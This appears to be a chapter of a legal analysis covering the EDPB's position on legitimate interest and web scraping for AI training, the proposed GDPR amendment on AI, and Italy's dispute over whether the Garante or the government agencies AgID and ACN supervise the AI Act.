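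### The European test for AI training

In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, which addresses the question the Garante had left open. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI models, but not that it always is. It also said that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Storing numbers instead of text does not automatically make a model anonymous. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, later use of the model may also be unlawful.

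The opinion covers AI models in general. For scraping there is now a draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened to comments until 30 October. It covers private companies only. The EDPB thinks consent will hardly ever work for scraped data. That leaves legitimate interest, for which the company must pass three tests:

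- It has a lawful, real and clearly stated interest, such as developing a chatbot that assists users.
- It needs the personal data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work as well. A company that scrapes everything it can find will have more trouble here than one that sets narrow criteria.
- People's interests and rights do not outweigh its own. This depends on how private the data are, what could happen to people as a result, what they could reasonably expect, and what safeguards the company has added.

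In one EDPB example, a company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, with no extra safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a company that builds a text model can generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible pages that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits how much the model memorises, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. Large developers meet some of these conditions, but probably not all of them.

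The draft also changes why the Garante's advice matters. Under the EDPB's approach, developers should leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. If a platform prohibits scraping this way, its users cannot reasonably expect AI companies to take their posts, which counts against the company in the balancing test. The town council's robots.txt file would therefore help its staff legally, even if a bot ignored it.

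A missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent to scraping. However, the EDPB thinks users of an open platform can expect scraping if the platform tells them it may happen, which leaves some of the burden with the sites.

Sensitive data are the hardest part because a scraper that covers much of the web will collect some whatever filters it uses, and legitimate interest alone never justifies processing them. A CV, for example, may reveal a disability or trade union membership. The EDPB relies on a 2019 judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*, in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the ban on processing sensitive data only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this may also help an AI developer that collects sensitive data unintentionally. The developer would have to filter before collection, delete any sensitive data it finds afterwards,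 test whether the model leaks such data, and monitor its output.

The comparison with search engines may not be right, because a search engine can remove a link when somebody complains, while the EDPB itself says that personal data cannot easily be deleted from a trained model. The EDPB does ask developers to show, case by case, that their processing resembles a search engine's.

### The proposal to change the GDPR

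The EU may settle part of this by legislation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included a new GDPR article, 88c, on legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. The member states resisted at first, and in April 2026 Agence Europe published a report headlined *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. About five weeks later, a compromise text of 21 May brought the idea back, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

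In the Council's version, now Article 88bis, companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of that legal basis, and so would the right to object. Training data could contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue. A company that found sensitive data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. These rules are close to what the EDPB derives from the search engine judgment, but they would have a firmer basis in legislation.

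The privacy organisation noyb reads the article very differently. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old chats and data about people who were never a company's customers. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions apply to all processing anyway.

noyb is right about the safeguards. Whether the processing would be automatically lawful depends on how much the new article presumes. If it only confirms that developing AI is a legitimate interest, companies must still pass the tests of necessity and balancing, and little changes from the EDPB's draft. If courts read it as a general permission, the balancing test could become a formality. Cornelißen's account supports the narrower reading, but an article with no effect would be an odd thing to negotiate for a year, and companies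 would surely argue for the broader one.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so the votes were not necessarily about AI training. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position, and its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Rudl expects the Parliament to decide in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating the final text with the Council.

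## Who should supervise the AI Act in Italy

Each member state chooses who enforces the AI Act, but Article 70 requires it to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify some AI systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market or in use, and can fine companies that break the rules. Both must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".

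Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law intact, so the Garante keeps its GDPR powers over any AI system that processes personal data. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, for example, the Garante can examine how the software uses their CVs. The market surveillance authority, a role the Garante also wanted, is responsible for checking whether the software keeps proper logs and lets a human overrule it.

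### The Garante's bid

In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggested that the national authorities should supervise AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act two months earlier. The Garante made the same case on 9 March 2022 at an informal hearing before two committees of the Chamber of Deputies.

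In chapter 16 of its annual report, the Garante recalled that hearing and argued that it should have the leading role because AI is closely connected with personal data and whoever enforces the Act must be fully independent.

Stanzione made the Garante's bid formal on 25 March 2024, twelve days after the European Parliament approved the Act, in a letter to the presidents of both chambers of the Italian parliament and to the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. In the letter, *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a* (2024), he proposed that the Garante supervise the whole Act while the government kept the tasks of promoting AI and writing secondary rules. Companies and citizens would then deal with one authority instead of two, and the Garante already had experience with automated decisions under the GDPR.

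The letter also warned that if Italy chose another body for AI, the Italian law would be unlawful unless it included coordination rules that protected the Garante's role. The warning was based on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which require an independent authority to control the processing of personal data.

The argument from personal data is the weaker of the two. It shows that the Garante must be involved, which Article 2(7) already ensures, but checking whether a system withstands a cyberattack takes different skills from checking whether a company had a legal basis for its data. A single authority also could not supervise everything, because the Act normally assigns the high-risk systems of banks and insurers to the financial supervisors, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to the Commission's AI Office.

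For other systems, the role of market surveillance authority would have been valuable to the Garante. Such an authority can act in its own country regardless of where the supplier has its European office. The one-stop shop, on which the Rome court based its annulment of the ChatGPT fine, would therefore not have prevented the Garante from acting.

The argument from independence is better, though Article 70 requires less independence than the Garante suggested. The article mainly governs how authorities use their powers, whereas the GDPR also bars data protection authorities from taking instructions from anyone and requires them to have their own staff and budget. The Garante thought the AI Act called for similarly strict independence because the Act protects fundamental rights. Villani (2024), in *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act*, also connects the authorities' impartiality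 with that aim, and notes that they will have investigative and corrective powers.

In his July 2024 speech, Stanzione extended this point by citing the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who described rights of freedom as a "frontier territory" where majority rule reaches its limits. On this view, a body that depends on the parliamentary majority should not supervise a technology that affects those rights so deeply. But in April 2024 the Cabinet had already approved a bill that gave the job to two government agencies.

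### What Article 74(8) reserves

Stanzione also told Parliament that the Act reserves some powers for data protection authorities, especially where algorithms could deepen an imbalance of power or exploit people's vulnerability. The provision is Article 74(8), which covers these high-risk systems from the list in Annex III of the Act:

- biometric systems, such as facial recognition, for law enforcement, border management, justice and democracy;
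- other law enforcement systems, such as lie detectors;
- systems for migration, asylum and border control, such as software that helps officials assess asylum applications;
- systems for justice and democratic processes, such as tools that help judges interpret the law or that someone uses to influence an election.

For all of these, a state must designate its data protection authority or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those articles require complete independence, a transparent appointment procedure and protection against arbitrary dismissal. The Garante's letter of March 2024 quotes Article 74(8) but ends the quotation just before this alternative, and it describes data protection authorities as the only authorities with a reserved competence.

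Strictly speaking, the Act reserves these fields for highly independent authorities, of which data protection authorities are the obvious example. This broader wording made little practical difference in Italy, because agencies that answer to the government could hardly meet the conditions, and creating a new authority for four categories of AI system would have been a lot of trouble when the Garante already existed.

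Article 74(8) gives little support to the authority's bid for a wider role. The Act expressly requires strictly independent supervision of AI in policing, migration, justice and democracy, so its drafters presumably accepted less independence for education, employment and critical infrastructure. Stanzione concluded instead that an authority which must supervise the most sensitive systems should supervise the others too. That would be convenient, but the article does not require it.

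### Why the government chose its own agencies

The government chose AgID, the agency for digital public administration, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, to supervise the AI Act. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director general, and AgID also works under the prime minister's office.

The tasks in the bill suggest the reasoning behind it. AgID would promote AI and approve the bodies that certify it, while ACN would supervise the systems. The bill also called cybersecurity an "essential precondition" for its other principles, such as transparency and human control.

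The government set out its aims more fully in the explanatory report to a later decree (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). It wanted to prevent the risks of AI while making full use of it for innovation, competitiveness and administrative efficiency. It justified separate roles for the financial supervisors by their "specific know-how", and the same reasoning supports a separate role for ACN, at least for the Act's rules on robustness and security. At the press conference on the decrees, undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano called Italy the first nation with comprehensive national legislation on AI (Briotti, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, 2026).

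The objection about independence remains unanswered. AgID has to promote AI and also vet the bodies that certify it, so it may be reluctant to slow companies down. The prime minister appoints the head of ACN, which may have to investigate ministries in the same government. The bill also exempted ACN's own use of AI for national security.

The opposition Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, Deputati PD, argued that a government agency should not manage AI, whoever is in power. It called for a single independent authority and warned that splitting the powers would cause confusion.

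Other countries made different choices. According to Villani, by 2024 the Netherlands had chosen its data protection authority, Austria had chosen its telecoms regulator, and Spain had created a new agency. The Dutch authority had been coordinating the supervision of algorithms since 2023, so it was a more natural candidate than most. Spain's agency is attached to a ministry, so it is closer to the Italian model.

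### What the Garante asked for in 2024

By August 2024 the Garante had stopped trying to block the government's choice. In its opinion no. 477 of 2 August, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), the Garante took note of it, repeated that it disagreed, and approved the bill on a long list of conditions. The table compares its main requests on supervision with the government's draft decree of June 2026.

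| Request in August 2024 | Position in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Designation as market surveillance authority under Article 74(8) | Accepted |
| A seat for a board member on the committee that coordinates the AI authorities | Apparently not accepted; a clause protects the Garante's powers instead |
| AgID and ACN to send it files that raise data protection issues, and to ask its opinion | Partly accepted; they must arrange to share information "where necessary" |
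| A role in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | Missing |
| Recognition as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 | Open; the draft requires coordination with such authorities, and the Garante expects to be among them |

The Garante had also hoped to be the authority that approves police use of real-time biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of suspects. The Act allows this only in limited cases, and normally after a court or an independent administrative authority has approved it. The Garante pointed out that the police must notify it of each use anyway, so letting it approve each use too would save paperwork.

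There is a good case for having a judge approve particular uses instead of the Garante. Italian judges already authorise wiretaps, and if the Garante approved a use, it would later have to investigate complaints about its own decision. The government covered police use of AI in a separate decree. In July 2026 the Garante asked for stronger safeguards on biometrics in that decree (Dosi, 2026, *AI Act, il Garante Privacy interviene sui decreti attuativi*).

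Some of the Garante's requests went beyond supervision. It wanted the bill's rules on AI at work to cover recruitment, because employers often use AI to select candidates. The 2026 draft partly does this by barring employers from leaving decisions about hiring, or about changing or ending a contract, entirely to a machine.

### Law 132 and the decree of 2026

The Italian Parliament took more than a year over the bill. The Senate passed it on 20 March 2025 and the Chamber amended it on 25 June, so it became Law 132 only on 23 September, after the EU's 2 August deadline for designating authorities. The law made AgID the notifying authority and made ACN both the market surveillance authority and Italy's contact point for the EU. It confirmed the role of the financial supervisors and left the details to government decrees.

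The Cabinet gave preliminary approval to the main decree on 10 June 2026. On 3 July the government sent it to Parliament without waiting for the opinions of the Garante, AgID or ACN, and asked the committees to hurry. Stanzione (2026), in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, addressed the two Chamber committees that had heard the Garante's original bid in 2022.

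The draft divided up high-risk systems according to what they do:

- ACN supervises software that screens job applicants, because it is responsible for everything that the law does not give to someone else.
- The Bank of Italy supervises a bank's system for scoring borrowers.
- IVASS, the insurance supervisor, covers a system that sets the price of someone's health insurance.
- The Garante supervises facial recognition for the police.

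Consob, the stock market regulator, is also on the list of authorities, although it seems to have nothing to supervise under the Act's current list of high-risk systems. All four systems process personal data, so the Garante can also apply data protection law to them. A company that sells recruitment software may therefore have to answer to ACN for its logs and to the Garante for its data, the duplication the Garante had warned about.

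The draft is meant to manage this through cooperation. AgID, ACN and the financial supervisors must agree with the Garante on how to exchange information. ACN and the Garante must also work together on systems that are not high-risk but operate in the fields covered by Article 74(8). Any exchange of information must respect data protection law and be limited to what is necessary.

The Garante approved this division on 14 July 2026 in its opinion no. 532, the *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), but set four conditions. These included the power to issue guidelines in its own field, as the other authorities could. The Garante also asked that its fines follow the privacy code's procedure, including the rules on where the money goes. It again asked for a role in sandbox projects that use personal data, which Article 57(10) of the Act requires.

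The remaining condition was about liability. When the police or immigration authorities want a biometric system that needs outside certification, the Act requires the Article 74(8) authority to assess it. So the Garante may have to certify a facial recognition system before the police can use it, and then supervise it afterwards. The Garante asked the government to specify whether the state would be directly responsible for these assessments.

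The Garante also said its funding was already too low for both its existing tasks and the new ones, which the decree was supposed to add at no extra cost to the state. This is a serious problem because certifying and inspecting police systems requires technical staff, and a supervisor that cannot hire them will mostly have to rely on what the suppliers tell it.

The final text, Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, came into force on 23 October. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* describes the same division of powers, with ACN as the general supervisor and the Garante responsible for the fields in Article 74(8).

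The Garante will probably have some time to prepare. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea (2026) published an amending regulation, 2026/1744. The European Parliament and the Council had both entered the negotiations on it seeking to postpone the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

### The Garante's own independence

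Doubts about the Garante's independence matter because it based its bid to supervise the AI Act on being independent. Parliament elects the Garante's board, so the parties decide who sits on it.

In November 2025, *Report*, an investigative programme on the public broadcaster RAI, questioned the independence of the Garante's board from political parties. The Garante had fined RAI over one of the programme's broadcasts weeks before. Opposition parties called on all the board's members to resign, but the board rejected the accusations and refused.

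The dispute weakens the Garante's claim to be independent of the political majority, but it does not strengthen the case for AgID and ACN. The government cannot dismiss members of the Garante's board for an unwelcome decision once Parliament has elected them, whereas the prime minister can replace the head of ACN.
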